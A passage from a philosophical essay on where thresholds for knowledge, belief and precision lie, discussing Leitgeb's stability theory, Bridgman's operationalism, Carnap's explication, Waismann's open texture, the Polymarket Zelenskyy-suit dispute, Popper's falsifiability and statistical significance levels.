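So far the question has been how much evidence turns belief into knowledge. Borges (2021), in *The diachronic threshold problem*, raises a matching question about losing knowledge. Liz knows that her bag contains one red marble and one black one. She repeatedly draws a marble and puts it back, and gets red 250 times in a row. By the end she no longer knows what is in the bag, even if it does contain one of each and she has just been extraordinarily unlucky. The question is which draw destroyed her knowledge.

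Borges uses this against infallibilists, who claim to avoid the threshold problem by requiring a probability of 1. Williamson, for example, holds that whatever a person knows has probability 1 on her evidence, but also that later evidence can take the knowledge away. If so, Liz must lose her knowledge at some draw. An infallibilist who says she never loses it must let people dismiss any evidence against what they know. A man who knows that his car is in the car park could then ignore a sheriff who calls to say it is at the bottom of a lake, without going to look. This is a serious difficulty for Williamson but less of one for BonJour, who can reply that Liz's evidence was never conclusive, so she had no knowledge to lose. Borges thinks this reply would leave nobody justified in believing anything, but BonJour accepts that knowledge is rare and can still say that Liz had very good reasons.

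One draw matters more than it appears to. Suppose Liz starts by thinking that the bag is a million times as likely to hold one marble of each colour as two reds. A red marble is twice as likely to come from a bag with two reds, so each red she draws halves those odds. After 16 reds they are about 15 to 1, a probability of 0.94. After 17 they are under 8 to 1, or 0.88. If acting on a mistake about the bag would be nine times as bad as ignoring the truth, she should stop relying on her belief at the seventeenth draw. If the stakes are as vague as in the milk example, the seventeenth draw leaves her in the borderline region and the eighteenth, which lowers the probability to 0.79, puts her clearly below it.

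So stakes can explain why a particular draw changes what Liz should do, but that draw is a much bigger step than a single hair. The sorites returns if the steps are smaller. If a bag of 1,000 marbles contained either 500 reds or 501, each draw would provide almost no evidence, and no stakes that anyone could state would explain why the line falls at one draw rather than the next.

### Interests and the sorites argument

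The American philosopher Delia Graff Fara proposed in 2000 that interests could also answer the second question, about the edge of the line. In her view, "tall" means roughly "significantly taller than is typical", and what counts as significant depends on people's interests. People nearly always have an interest in not wasting effort. A nurse comparing thermometers 60 and 61 would gain nothing worthwhile by treating them differently, so for her present purposes they are the same, and either both are fine enough or neither is.

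The same happens when she turns to 74 and 75, or to any other pair. There is always a last thermometer that is fine enough, but the line never falls between the two she is comparing, because comparing them makes them equivalent for her purposes. Each conditional in the sorites is therefore true when she considers it, although the generalisation is false at every moment. This view preserves classical logic, as epistemicism does, and it gives a more satisfying reason why nobody can find the line, which is that looking for it moves it.

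Fara's theory fits "fine enough" very well, since the phrase already refers to a job, but it fits "tall" less well, since a mountain doesn't seem to stop being tall when climbers lose interest in it. The theory also has trouble when no one is comparing any pair of thermometers. If the ward's needs stay fixed overnight while the thermometers lie in a drawer, Fara has to say that one of them is the last that is fine enough, but the ward's interests are surely too rough to determine which. She then needs either a hidden fact, as Williamson does, or a range of acceptable answers.

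### How finely the possibilities are divided

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb derives a threshold for belief from a requirement that beliefs be stable, and here purposes come in indirectly. He takes from Hume the idea that believing something is a steady state. A rational person's beliefs should remain more probable than not when she supposes anything that they leave open. Let K be the set of possibilities that she has not ruled out. K is stable if P(K | E) > 1/2 for every supposition E that has some probability and is compatible with K. (Leitgeb allows other values than 1/2, but the idea is the same.)

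When the number of possibilities is finite, a simple test is whether each possibility in K is more probable than everything outside K put together. This is because the hardest supposition for K is that the truth is either K's least probable member or something outside K. If that member has probability m and everything outside K has total probability q, then K's probability on this supposition is m/(m + q), which is above 1/2 only if m is greater than q. The "steps" that Flaminio and colleagues describe pass this test.

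Suppose that the probabilities for the man with the lost key are 0.6 for his coat, 0.3 for his bag and 0.1 for anywhere else. He can believe that the key is in the coat, since 0.6 is more than 0.4, and his threshold for belief is then 0.6. He can instead believe only that it is in the coat or the bag, since 0.3 is more than 0.1, and his threshold is then 0.9. At a threshold of 0.7 closure would fail, since he would believe "coat or bag" and "coat or elsewhere" but not "coat".

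Leitgeb's theory thus explains why some thresholds are better than others, and it lets a person believe whatever follows from her beliefs without being certain of them. But it does not always pick out a single threshold. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the probabilities alone do not determine the stable set, so the choice between 0.6 and 0.9 has to depend on something else, perhaps how much caution the situation calls for.

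The stable sets also depend on how finely the man divides the possibilities.

| Division | Probabilities | Stable beliefs short of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Coat, bag, elsewhere | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | at 0.6 and 0.9 |
| The coat's two pockets, bag, elsewhere | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | at 0.9 only |
| Each of the three places split into 100 equal parts | 100 each of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 | none |

In the second row, he loses the belief that the key is in his coat merely by distinguishing the left pocket from the right. There is some reason for this, because his belief was fragile. If he found the left pocket empty, the probability that the key is in his coat would fall to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. He could not consider that supposition on the coarser division. In the third row, he cannot rule out even one of the least probable parts, because it has a probability of 0.001 and so do the 99 others like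 it that remain, so only certainty is stable. Making the parts slightly unequal would hardly help, since he could then rule out only the least probable one.

Critics have mostly objected that the theory lets people believe too little. Douven and Rott report Rott's earlier complaint that it is too sceptical, and that a similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly does much better. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the demand for stability but still makes belief relative to a question that divides up the possibilities. Staffel (2016) argues that rational belief must meet further constraints, which leave the stability theory with nothing to explain. She doubts that any theory can succeed if it ignores what beliefs are about.

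Court cases show most clearly why the division matters. Suppose 100 people are in a museum and 99 of them got in without paying, but nobody knows which one paid. If the only possibilities are that a given visitor paid or that she didn't, the belief that she didn't pay is stable at 0.99. If the possibilities are the 100 candidates for the person who paid, the case is like a fair lottery, and no belief short of certainty is stable. Most people think it would be wrong to convict her on the numbers alone, which favours the finer division. Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, uses Leitgeb's theory to defend the view that a court should convict exactly when it is rational to believe the defendant guilty, and argues that this solves the problem of purely statistical evidence. He also answers Staffel's objections. But anyone who uses the theory this way needs a reason, beyond the probabilities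 themselves, to choose one division over the other.

The division more plausibly depends on the question a person is trying to answer than on free choice. If people could choose it freely, they could give themselves a belief by ignoring a distinction, and get rid of an unwelcome one by drawing more distinctions. The museum's lawyer would choose two possibilities and the visitor's lawyer 100. If the man only needs to decide whether to go back for his coat, it doesn't matter which pocket the key is in, but it does if he is telling his son over the phone where to put his hand. A question like that can make a division into hundreds of parts pointless, but it seldom settles every distinction, and people often move between questions without noticing. Someone who starts by wondering whether the key is in his coat may already be half wondering which pocket it is in. There may then be no fact about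 which division he is using or, on Leitgeb's theory, what he ought to believe.

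## The view that a stated test sets the line

The two lawyers in the museum case can each divide up the possibilities to suit themselves only because nobody made a rule beforehand. A hospital that buys thermometers can make one by stating a test and accepting whatever passes. On the view that such tests set the line, whether thermometer 60 is fine enough has no answer until somebody states a test, and then it has a definite one. Philosophers call such a definition operational because it specifies the procedure and the result that decide whether a term applies.

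The view explains why two buyers can agree about how accurate thermometer 78 is, and about what the ward needs, yet find nothing that would settle whether it is fine enough. Their question is incomplete because they have not specified a test. This explanation is simpler than the epistemicist's hidden line or the supervaluationist's gap in meaning. Once the buyers agree on a test, they will quickly agree about thermometer 78, and anyone who wonders where the line came from can look it up. The tolerance principle also loses its appeal, because someone who has read the rule "an error of at most 0.50 of a degree" will not be tempted to think that 0.51 must pass as well.

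### Where two tests put the line

Suppose the hospital's rule is that a thermometer must never err by more than half a degree. Thermometer 50 passes and 51 fails.

Suppose instead that a thermometer must misclassify fewer than 1 in 100 patients. Each patient's temperature is either 37 or 38.5 degrees, and nurses treat any reading above 37.75 as a fever. A mistake then requires an error of more than 0.75 of a degree, so thermometers 0 to 75 never misclassify anyone. If a thermometer's errors are spread evenly between its two extremes, thermometer n misclassifies a share (n − 75)/2n of patients when n is above 75. Thermometer 76 is therefore the last to pass, because it misclassifies 1/152 of patients, or about 0.7 per cent, while thermometer 77 misclassifies 2/154, or about 1.3 per cent.

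Thermometer 60 therefore fails the half-degree test and passes the one-in-a-hundred test, so two buyers who disagree about it may have different tests in mind. But the one-in-a-hundred test sets a line only under assumptions about patients and errors, and other assumptions move the line a long way.

| Test | Assumptions | Last to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs by more than half a degree | none | 50 |
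| Misclassifies fewer than 1 in 100 | patients at 37 or 38.5, errors spread evenly | 76 |
| Misclassifies fewer than 1 in 100 | the same patients, but errors become steadily rarer towards the extremes | 87 |
| Misclassifies fewer than 1 in 100 | one patient in ten lies within half a degree of 37.75, spread evenly, as are the errors | 19 |

The task in the last row is harder because many of the patients are close to the dividing line. A committee that wrote only "fewer than 1 in 100 patients" would not have specified which task it meant.

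### Bridgman's operations

The classic statement of the view is Percy Bridgman's *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Bridgman, an American physicist, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), every known pressure gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep devising new ways to measure them. This understandably led him to wonder what "pressure" means where no gauge works.

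His answer was that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations". To know what "length" means is to know how to lay a rod along an object and count how many times it fits. He thought Einstein had shown the value of this approach. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, until Einstein asked what procedure would decide it and found that the result depends on how the observer is moving.

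Bridgman held that a question has no meaning if no operation could answer it. One of his examples is whether everything in the solar system might be changing size together as it travels through space. Measuring rods would change too, so no measurement could reveal the change, and he concluded that the question is meaningless. On this account, "Is thermometer 60 fine enough, leaving all tests aside?" is incomplete, like asking whether the station is north without saying north of what. It has no hidden answer, and "neither" does not answer it either.

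### Whether different tests define different concepts

Bridgman accepted that two sets of operations give two concepts, which strictly ought to have different names. Surveyors measure large plots of land by sighting along beams of light, so what they measure is not quite what a rod measures. He still allowed both to be called "length" because the two methods agree, within experimental error, wherever both can be used. He regarded the shared name as a convenience that might have to be given up if more accurate measurements showed that the methods disagree.

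The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would have endlessly many kinds of length and temperature, when it aims for a simple and unified account of nature. But Bridgman had held from the start that scientists must show, not assume, that two methods measure the same thing. That seems reasonable, and for thermometers it amounts to honest labelling. The half-degree test and the one-in-a-hundred test disagree about every thermometer from 51 to 76, so a hospital that uses both should say which one it applied when it writes "fine enough" on the box.

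Donald Gillies raised the more serious objection that if a test defines a concept, nobody can ask whether the test is any good. Suppose the hospital tries each thermometer on 1,000 patients, half of them feverish, and passes those that misclassify fewer than ten. With evenly spread errors, thermometer 76 makes between six and seven mistakes in a thousand on average, but will fail about one such trial in eight by bad luck. Thermometer 77 should fail, but will pass about one in six. Anybody would say that these trials gave the wrong result. But if "fine enough" only means passing the trial, the trial cannot be wrong, and a thermometer that passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday must have stopped being fine enough in between.

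The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an eighteenth-century episode in which people judged a test by something other than another test. The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of kilns hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and used the shrinkage to build a scale that started at red heat, well above the range of any mercury thermometer. A strict operationalist would say he was measuring a new quantity. Yet everyone, including Wedgwood, wanted to know what his numbers meant in degrees Fahrenheit, and his conversion put his air-furnace at 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe such figures. Chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point could not be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's scale implied.

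Daniell's argument relied on what people knew from heating and melting things, not on a rival thermometer, and that knowledge was enough to give "temperature" a meaning beyond the range of mercury. "Fine enough" also has some meaning before anyone chooses a test, because a test that passed thermometer 500 and failed thermometer 0 would obviously be wrong. So Bridgman went too far in equating meanings with operations, as he later conceded. Edward Tolman, one of the psychologists who took up Bridgman's ideas in the 1930s, measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last meal without denying that hunger is a feeling, and by the 1950s many of his colleagues treated such definitions as provisional tools. A more modest view remains, on which a test settles the cases that ordinary use leaves open.

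### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this modest view into a method, which he called explication. It replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one, without claiming that the old word meant the new thing all along. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, sets out Carnap's four requirements using his example of replacing "warmer", as judged by touch, with "temperature":

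- *Similarity.* People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. What feels warmer usually has a higher temperature.
- *Exactness.* The new concept has explicit rules of use, which thermometers supply here.
- *Fruitfulness.* It helps to state general laws, such as the law relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume.
- *Simplicity.* The rules and laws are as simple as the other requirements allow.

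A definition can depart from a word's ordinary use if that makes the concept more fruitful. Whales were once a clear case of "fish", but biologists excluded them because a narrower concept was more useful. In 2006 Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, was a borderline case of "planet". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the definition astronomers adopted that year, which requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded both Eris and Pluto.

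On the earlier assumption that acceptable cut-offs for "fine enough" run from 30 to 80, the half-degree test only settles cases that were left open, because it puts the line at 50. The version of the one-in-a-hundred test that puts the line at 87 also admits seven thermometers that were clearly too coarse. Carnap would allow this if the hospital gained enough by it. On his account, explications are only better or worse for a purpose, and several can exist side by side, so he would not ask which test is correct.

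The method applies to epistemic thresholds. Scientists often say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes how Carnap replaced the word with two exact concepts. Evidence E *absolutely* confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above a chosen threshold. E *incrementally* confirms H if it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Suppose the threshold is 0.9. A damp patch that raises the probability of a roof leak from 0.1 to 0.4 confirms the leak incrementally but not absolutely. A dry week that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95 still confirms the leak absolutely, because 0.95 is above the threshold, but does not confirm it incrementally.

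Some disputes about whether evidence is "enough" must come from confusing the incremental and absolute concepts of confirmation, and separating them ends those disputes. The incremental concept has a natural cut-off, the point at which the evidence makes no difference, but the absolute concept has none. Carnap's definition includes a threshold but does not give its value, so someone has to choose one. A person who decides to count any credence above 0.95 as "belief" can admit that 0.949 would have done as well. Keefe's complaint that any such number looks arbitrary would count against a claim about what "belief" already means, but not against a stipulation.

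### Whether a new definition changes the subject

P. F. Strawson, an English philosopher who studied ordinary language, criticized explication for this. He wrote in 1963 that to answer a philosophical question about an everyday concept by defining a scientific one is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

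Pinder argues that critics have turned this objection into a slogan. On his reading, Strawson thinks a philosophical problem arises when an argument seems sound but its conclusion seems unacceptable. To solve the problem, one must show either where the argument fails or why the conclusion is acceptable, and explain why it seemed otherwise. Someone puzzled that the same bath can feel warm to one man and cold to another wants to know whether the water is really warm, and he cannot learn that from a thermometer reading of 31 degrees.

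The sorites argument is a problem of this kind. The half-degree rule makes one of its 500 conditionals false, the one from thermometer 50 to 51. But a nurse who had never heard of the rule found all 500 plausible, and the rule does not explain what was wrong with her reasoning or why it appealed to her.

Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise from imprecise language, and that replacing it with a more precise language may make them disappear without losing anything of value. He added that ordinary language is not a fixed part of the human mind, and that no sharp boundary separates it from the languages scientists construct. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) finds Carnap's reply inadequate but thinks explication can be defended in another way.

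Strawson seems right about the paradox. Stipulating a line does not show whether there was already one to find. But the buyers wanted to know which thermometers to order, not how to solve the sorites, and for them a change of subject may be an improvement. An epistemicist and a supervaluationist can both accept the committee's rule and still disagree about what "fine enough" meant before the committee adopted it.

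### Cases the rule did not foresee

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher, argued in 1945 that no definition can cover every possible case. In his example, someone checks whether there is a cat next door and finds one. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people use the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann called this feature of words open texture.

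*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) explains how Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A word like "heap" is vague because people already waver over actual heaps, and a more accurate rule can fix this. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man "tall" if he is at least 1.835 metres. "Gold" may not be vague in this way, but it has open texture because a metal could turn up that passed every chemical test for gold and gave off an unknown radiation, and no rule written today can anticipate every case of that sort.

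The half-degree test has open texture too. Suppose a new thermometer flashes 39.2 for a second before settling on 37.1, the patient's true temperature. It is unclear whether it has erred by more than half a degree. The committee could say that only the settled reading counts, but a similar problem would arise with a model that never quite settles.

Ben-Yami (2025) complains in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The cat example supports this complaint. Waismann starts with whether a person who sees and strokes a cat can be *certain* that it is one, then moves, without marking the change, to a creature for which there may be no right answer. Only theிsecond case threatens the view that tests set lines, and the threat is limited, because a rule that fails for a cat the size of a house still works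 for ordinary cats. When an odd case arises, people can decide it, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms. For example, now that technology allows one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child, people have begun to speak of biological and gestational mothers.

A test can also be useful without being perfectly exact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Arne Naess's comparative standard, on which one expression is more precise than another if it allows some of the same interpretations, no new ones, and fewer overall. The half-degree rule easily meets that standard, even with the flashing thermometer unresolved. So the claim that a stated test gives a definite answer should be limited to the cases its writers provided for, which may well be every case the hospital meets.

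### Definitional uncertainty

Metrologists, who study measurement, call the part of this problem that concerns quantities definitional uncertainty. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines it as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the "finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand", where a measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. It is the lowest uncertainty that any measurement of that quantity can achieve in practice. A better instrument cannot reduce it, but changing the definition alters it.

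A metal disc might measure 20.00 millimetres across in one direction and 20.03 in another. A ruler marked in whole millimetres will not show the difference. A micrometer will give different readings depending on how the disc lies, and none of them is mistaken, because "the diameter of the disc" does not specify a direction. "The average diameter over all directions, at 20 degrees Celsius" is more precise, but some uncertainty remains. Bridgman described stacking precision gauge blocks to measure ever smaller lengths. First dirt between the blocks matters, then films of moisture, then films of gas, and finally the atomic structure of the blocks, which leaves them without definite edges.

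The same thing happens on the ward. If the temperature under a patient's tongue varies by a tenth of a degree from spot to spot, even a perfect thermometer cannot give "the patient's temperature" more precisely than that. A tenth of a degree is ten places along the series, so the half-degree test cannot separate thermometers 50 and 51 on a patient. Whether a reading is wrong by 0.45 or 0.55 depends on which spot's temperature counts as the true value. The hospital can get a sharper line by testing its thermometers in a well-stirred water bath, whose temperature varies much less, but that test is slightly further from the job of measuring patients' temperatures.

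Definitional uncertainty differs from ordinary ignorance in that a better instrument cannot remove it. Someone who has read 20.01 on a micrometer may not know whether the instrument is out by a hundredth, but she could find out with a better one. No instrument could give her the "real" diameter to a thousandth, because nobody has defined it that finely. Metrologists disagree about how to treat the two. *Measurement uncertainty redefined* reports that in July 2025 the JCGM held a webinar on a proposal to define measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about a measurand's true value. Some metrologists object that this definition leaves out measurands that are not defined finely enough to have a single true value.

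### The bet on Zelenskyy's suit

In 2025 a written criterion failed publicly, with a great deal of money at stake. On 22 May, Polymarket, an online betting site where people trade on yes-or-no questions, opened a market on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had dressed in military style since Russia's invasion. In late June he came to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt.

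Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* reports that the *New York Post* called Zelensky's outfit a suit in a headline, and so did Polymarket Intel, an account linked to the site. People who had bet on "no" replied that the jacket was too stylised to count. They also had a precedent, since Bankless reports that an identical market for May had ended in "no" although he wore a similar black outfit that month.

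The dispute was partly about which test the question set. Some people judged by the clothes themselves. DL News quotes Calvin Hamilton, who argued that the test was not whether the voters thought it was a suit but "if the media believes it is a suit". On that reading, the answer depended on newspaper reports, and the cut of the jacket did not matter.

Polymarket sends such disputes to UMA, a system in which anyone can propose an answer by putting up money, others can challenge it, and holders of a digital token vote. The first proposal was "yes", which others challenged. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three votes. "No suit yet" won 92.74 per cent of the voting power in the dispute of 25 June and 93.76 per cent in the dispute of 30 June. "No suit" won 93.25 per cent in the last dispute, which began on 4 July. The market closed on 8 July with the answer "no".

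By then people had traded $242 million on the question. That figure counts every trade, so the winners collected less. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that more than 57 per cent of the trading took place in the final six days, after the deadline had passed. What Zelenskyy had worn in June was no longer in doubt, so those late bets were on how other people would apply the word "suit".

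The vote gave a definite answer in the sense that it determined who got paid, and a strict operationalist could say that it was the real test. But the losers complained that the voters had got it wrong, and their complaint made sense even to people who disagreed with it. As with the unlucky thermometer trial, the complaint would make no sense if "wearing a suit" meant only "whatever UMA decides". The size of the majority does not settle the matter either, because the percentages count tokens, not people.

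Open texture explains little of this failure. A man in a dark jacket that is almost a suit jacket is an ordinary borderline case, and a similar outfit had raised the same issue weeks before. A clause about lapels and matching trousers could have settled the case in advance, as could one naming three newspapers whose descriptions would decide it. The two clauses might have given opposite answers, and whoever wrote the question would have had to choose between them.

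## Whether falsifiability can fix a threshold

The terms of the bet on Zelenskyy's suit didn't specify which clothes would make the answer "no". In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) asks scientists for a similar kind of specification. He holds that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it, and that more precise claims are more falsifiable. If so, falsifiability might show how precise a claim or measurement has to be, without reference to a purpose.

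### Precision and what a claim excludes

Popper compares two possible laws, "all planets move in circles" and "all planets move in ellipses". A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so an orbit that is not an ellipse contradicts both laws, while a stretched ellipse contradicts only the first. Popper calls the observations that a claim permits its range. If one claim's range lies inside another's, the claim with the smaller range excludes more, gives more information about the world and is easier to falsify.

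Falsifiability can rank the thermometers in the series by how much their readings rule out. Suppose a thermometer reads 38 degrees. If it is number 20, the patient's temperature is between 37.8 and 38.2, and if it is number 60, the temperature is between 37.4 and 38.6. Any temperature that contradicts the second claim also contradicts the first. But the ranking does not show which thermometers are accurate enough. Even number 500 supports a falsifiable claim, that the temperature is between 33 and 43, which a true temperature of 30 would contradict. Falsifiability rules out only claims that exclude nothing, such as "the patient has a fever or does not" or "the chance of rain is between 0 and 100 per cent". That threshold is sharp and does not depend on anyone's purposes, but every thermometer in the series meets it, including those that no nurse would use.

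The ranking also leaves some pairs of claims unordered. "All planets move in circles" is more precise than "all heavenly bodies on closed orbits move in ellipses", but it covers fewer bodies, so neither claim's range lies inside the other's. Likewise, neither of the intervals "between 37.0 and 37.4" and "between 37.3 and 37.9" contains the other. We could compare their widths, but Popper warns that putting numbers on how much a claim excludes brings in something beyond logic.

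Popper wants scientists to prefer the theories they can test most severely, and he infers that they should measure as precisely as possible. By this rule, a more precise claim is always better than a less precise one. The only statement that excludes as much as possible is a contradiction, which excludes everything.

Physicists give a measurement as an interval, as Robert Millikan did when he put the charge of the electron at 4.774 plus or minus 0.005 in the units of his day. Popper saw that each end of the interval then seems to need an interval of its own, and he accepts that the ends are themselves very small intervals with still smaller ones at their ends. This resembles Fine's hierarchy of blurred boundaries, but it causes less trouble because each layer is much narrower than the last and physicists can soon ignore the rest. Popper adds that this approach works only where there is a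 method of measurement. Somebody who judges the pitch of a note by ear, for example, can give only a very vague interval.

### Why a less precise claim is safer

The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed that precise claims are harder to assert with certainty. Walker, in *Theories of Knowledge*, quotes his remark that a law of physics has "a certitude much less immediate" than a law of common sense, though its predictions are far more detailed. In Duhem's illustration, a miner can say without hesitation that a stone contains gold, but a chemist who calls an ingot pure gold has to add "or nearly pure".

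Bertrand Russell (1923), in *Vagueness*, makes the same point about beliefs. Someone who believes that a man is tall is more likely to be right than someone who believes that he is between 6 feet 2 and 6 feet 3, because more possible heights would make the first belief true. In Russell's *The Analysis of Mind*, a vague thought is like a lump of putty thrown at a target, which flattens out and probably covers the bull's eye along with everything else. A precise thought is like a bullet. (Much of what Russell calls vagueness is coarseness. A small-scale map counts as vague for him because it leaves out the bends in a road.)

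The laws of probability support Duhem and Russell. If one claim entails another, it cannot be the more probable of the two, so "between 37.8 and 38.2" is at most as probable as "between 37.4 and 38.6". So when Popper's method ranks two claims, the more falsifiable one is never the more probable. Popper welcomed this, since he thought science should look for informative claims. But neither probability nor falsifiability can be the only goal, because a person can avoid all error by saying nothing and exclude every observation by contradicting herself.

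Russell says that a precise belief, if true, is often more useful than a vague one. Two glasses of water may look alike although one contains typhoid bacilli, and a drinker needs to know which. "This is a fungus" is less likely to be wrong than "this is a mushroom", but it is not much use to a cook. How much precision is worth having therefore depends on the purpose the belief serves, such as deciding what to drink or cook.

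Duhem also concluded that approximate laws are strictly neither true nor false. Walker rejects this, arguing that nobody calls a country's population figure untrue because it is approximate, since it is meant to be right only within a margin. This reply is convincing when the margin is stated. "The kettle takes five minutes, give or take one" is false if the kettle takes eight. "The kettle takes about five minutes" is false if it takes twenty, but if it takes eight, two people can disagree about whether the claim is false without either being mistaken. A vague claim like this is still falsifiable, but some observations are borderline cases of contradicting it.

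### Probability statements exclude nothing

A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain has used an exact number, but neither one dry day nor a long run of them contradicts her forecast. If she gives 100 independent events a probability of 0.7 each, the probability that none of them happens is 0.3 to the power of 100, which is tiny but greater than zero. Popper points out that repeating the test does not help, because a series of improbable runs is just one longer improbable run.

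If she keeps making her forecasts for ever, they imply that rainy days and dry days will both keep occurring. But they don't imply any deadline for the next dry day, so no finite run of rainy days can contradict them.

Popper admits that this seems fatal to his account of science, since physicists use probabilities all the time. He also shows that if they used them without restriction, they could "explain" any regularity as the result of chance. If particles moved entirely at random, for example, then given enough time there would almost certainly be a period in which they all happened to move just as the law of gravity requires. No observation would count against such an explanation.

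Popper's solution is a methodological rule that scientists should never explain an effect they can reproduce at will as a series of accidents. If the air in a flask once rushed to one side, a physicist could attribute it to chance or a mistake, but if she could make it happen again, she should treat the hypothesis that made it so improbable as refuted. Popper acknowledges that this is a decision and does not follow from logic alone.

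He also asks where "high improbability" begins, and answers that with enough events it hardly matters. Suppose a box contains 10²⁰ gas molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. If a physicist disregards deviations with a probability below one in a thousand, the share of molecules in the left half has to be within about 1.6 ten-billionths of one half. If she disregards only those below one in a million, the limit is about 2.4 ten-billionths. No pressure gauge could detect the difference, so she does not need to choose between the two thresholds.

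With 100 coin tosses, the same two choices allow the number of heads to differ from 50 by about 16 and about 24, so the choice matters a great deal. Popper originally said that such cases reduce to the large ones "without much difficulty", but in a later footnote he doubts this and says that they need very subtle statistical methods. His answer works well for gases, but it doesn't settle where the threshold lies for forecasters or for anyone who experiments on a few hundred people.

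### Sixty out of a hundred

Suppose 60 of the forecaster's 100 events occurred. To decide whether 60 is close enough to 70, a statistician can assume the forecasts were right and calculate the probability that 60 or fewer events would occur. The probability of exactly k events is C(100, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of 100. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 60 gives about 2.1 per cent.

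This figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. In a significance test, the statistician rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is below a chosen level. The test here is one-sided because it checks only whether events happen too rarely.

| Events that occur | Probability of that count or lower | Test at 5 per cent | Test at 0.5 per cent |
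|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 5.3 per cent | pass | pass |
| 61 | 3.4 per cent | fail | pass |
| 60 | 2.1 per cent | fail | pass |
| 58 | 0.7 per cent | fail | pass |
| 57 | 0.4 per cent | fail | fail |

The forecasts therefore fail at the 5 per cent level and pass at the 0.5 per cent level. Both results are calculated correctly, and the data give no reason to prefer either level. The result also depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. With 61 events, a two-sided test, which also includes counts at least as far above 70, would give a probability of about 6.3 per cent, and the forecasts would pass at both levels.

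Falsifiability does not help to choose the significance level. At 5 per cent, counts from 0 to 61 refute the forecasts, and at 0.5 per cent only counts from 0 to 57 do. By Popper's standard, the forecasts are more falsifiable at 5 per cent because more counts would refute them. They would be more falsifiable still at 20 per cent, and most falsifiable under a rule that rejected them whatever the count.

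His demand for effects that scientists can reproduce is more useful, because the statistician can apply it by checking another 100 forecasts. If the forecasts are right, the probability of getting 60 or fewer twice in a row is 0.021 squared, or about 1 in 2,300. A second count of 60 would therefore persuade many people who had dismissed the first. But the statistician still has to decide how many repetitions are enough.

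### Deciding what was observed

The count of 60 also depends on how borderline cases are classified. Suppose the events were rainy days, and a few drops fell on two of the 40 "dry" days. If those two days count as rainy, the total is 62 and the forecasts pass at 5 per cent. A sharp line between 61 and 62 can settle the matter only after someone has decided which of the hundred days were rainy, and "rainy" is a vague word.

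Popper thinks that every test depends on a decision about when to stop checking. A theory can be tested only against basic statements, which report that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time. But any basic statement can itself be tested. To test a report of rainfall, people can check the rain gauge, then the instrument that checked the gauge, and so on without a natural end, so at some point they have to decide to accept a statement. Popper compares science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop before they reach solid ground, when the piles are firm enough for the time being, and "firm enough" is another threshold.

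Popper also compares the decision to a jury's verdict. The jurors answer a definite question under rules meant to bring out the truth, and the court then applies the law to their answer. But the verdict is not true merely because they reached it, and a higher court can quash it. This separates Popper from a strict operationalist, for whom the result of the procedure could not be wrong.

If tests rest on decisions, a critic may suspect that scientists can accept or reject any theory they like. Popper replies that they decide only about single events, preferably ones that are easy to check and on which observers are likely to agree, and that these decisions determine the theory's fate. This does restrict scientists, and most days are plainly wet or plainly dry. Popper is less convincing when he says that experience can lead people to accept a basic statement but can no more justify it than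 "thumping the table" can. Someone standing in a downpour surely has a better reason to write "rain" than someone thumping a table. But in the case of the few drops, Popper is right that looking harder will not settle what to write and that somebody has to decide.

### The dispute over significance levels

In the forecasting example, the hypothesis being tested is the forecaster's own. Most experimenters instead test a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment has no effect, and hope to reject it and report a discovery. A stricter significance level makes rejection harder, which helps the forecaster but hinders the experimenters.

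Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed lowering the default significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Many published findings had failed to replicate, and they thought a leading cause was a low standard of evidence. They suggest calling results between the two levels "suggestive". Benjamin, Esarey and colleagues (2017), in *Questions and Answers*, add that the stricter level is not meant for relationships that several studies have already demonstrated.

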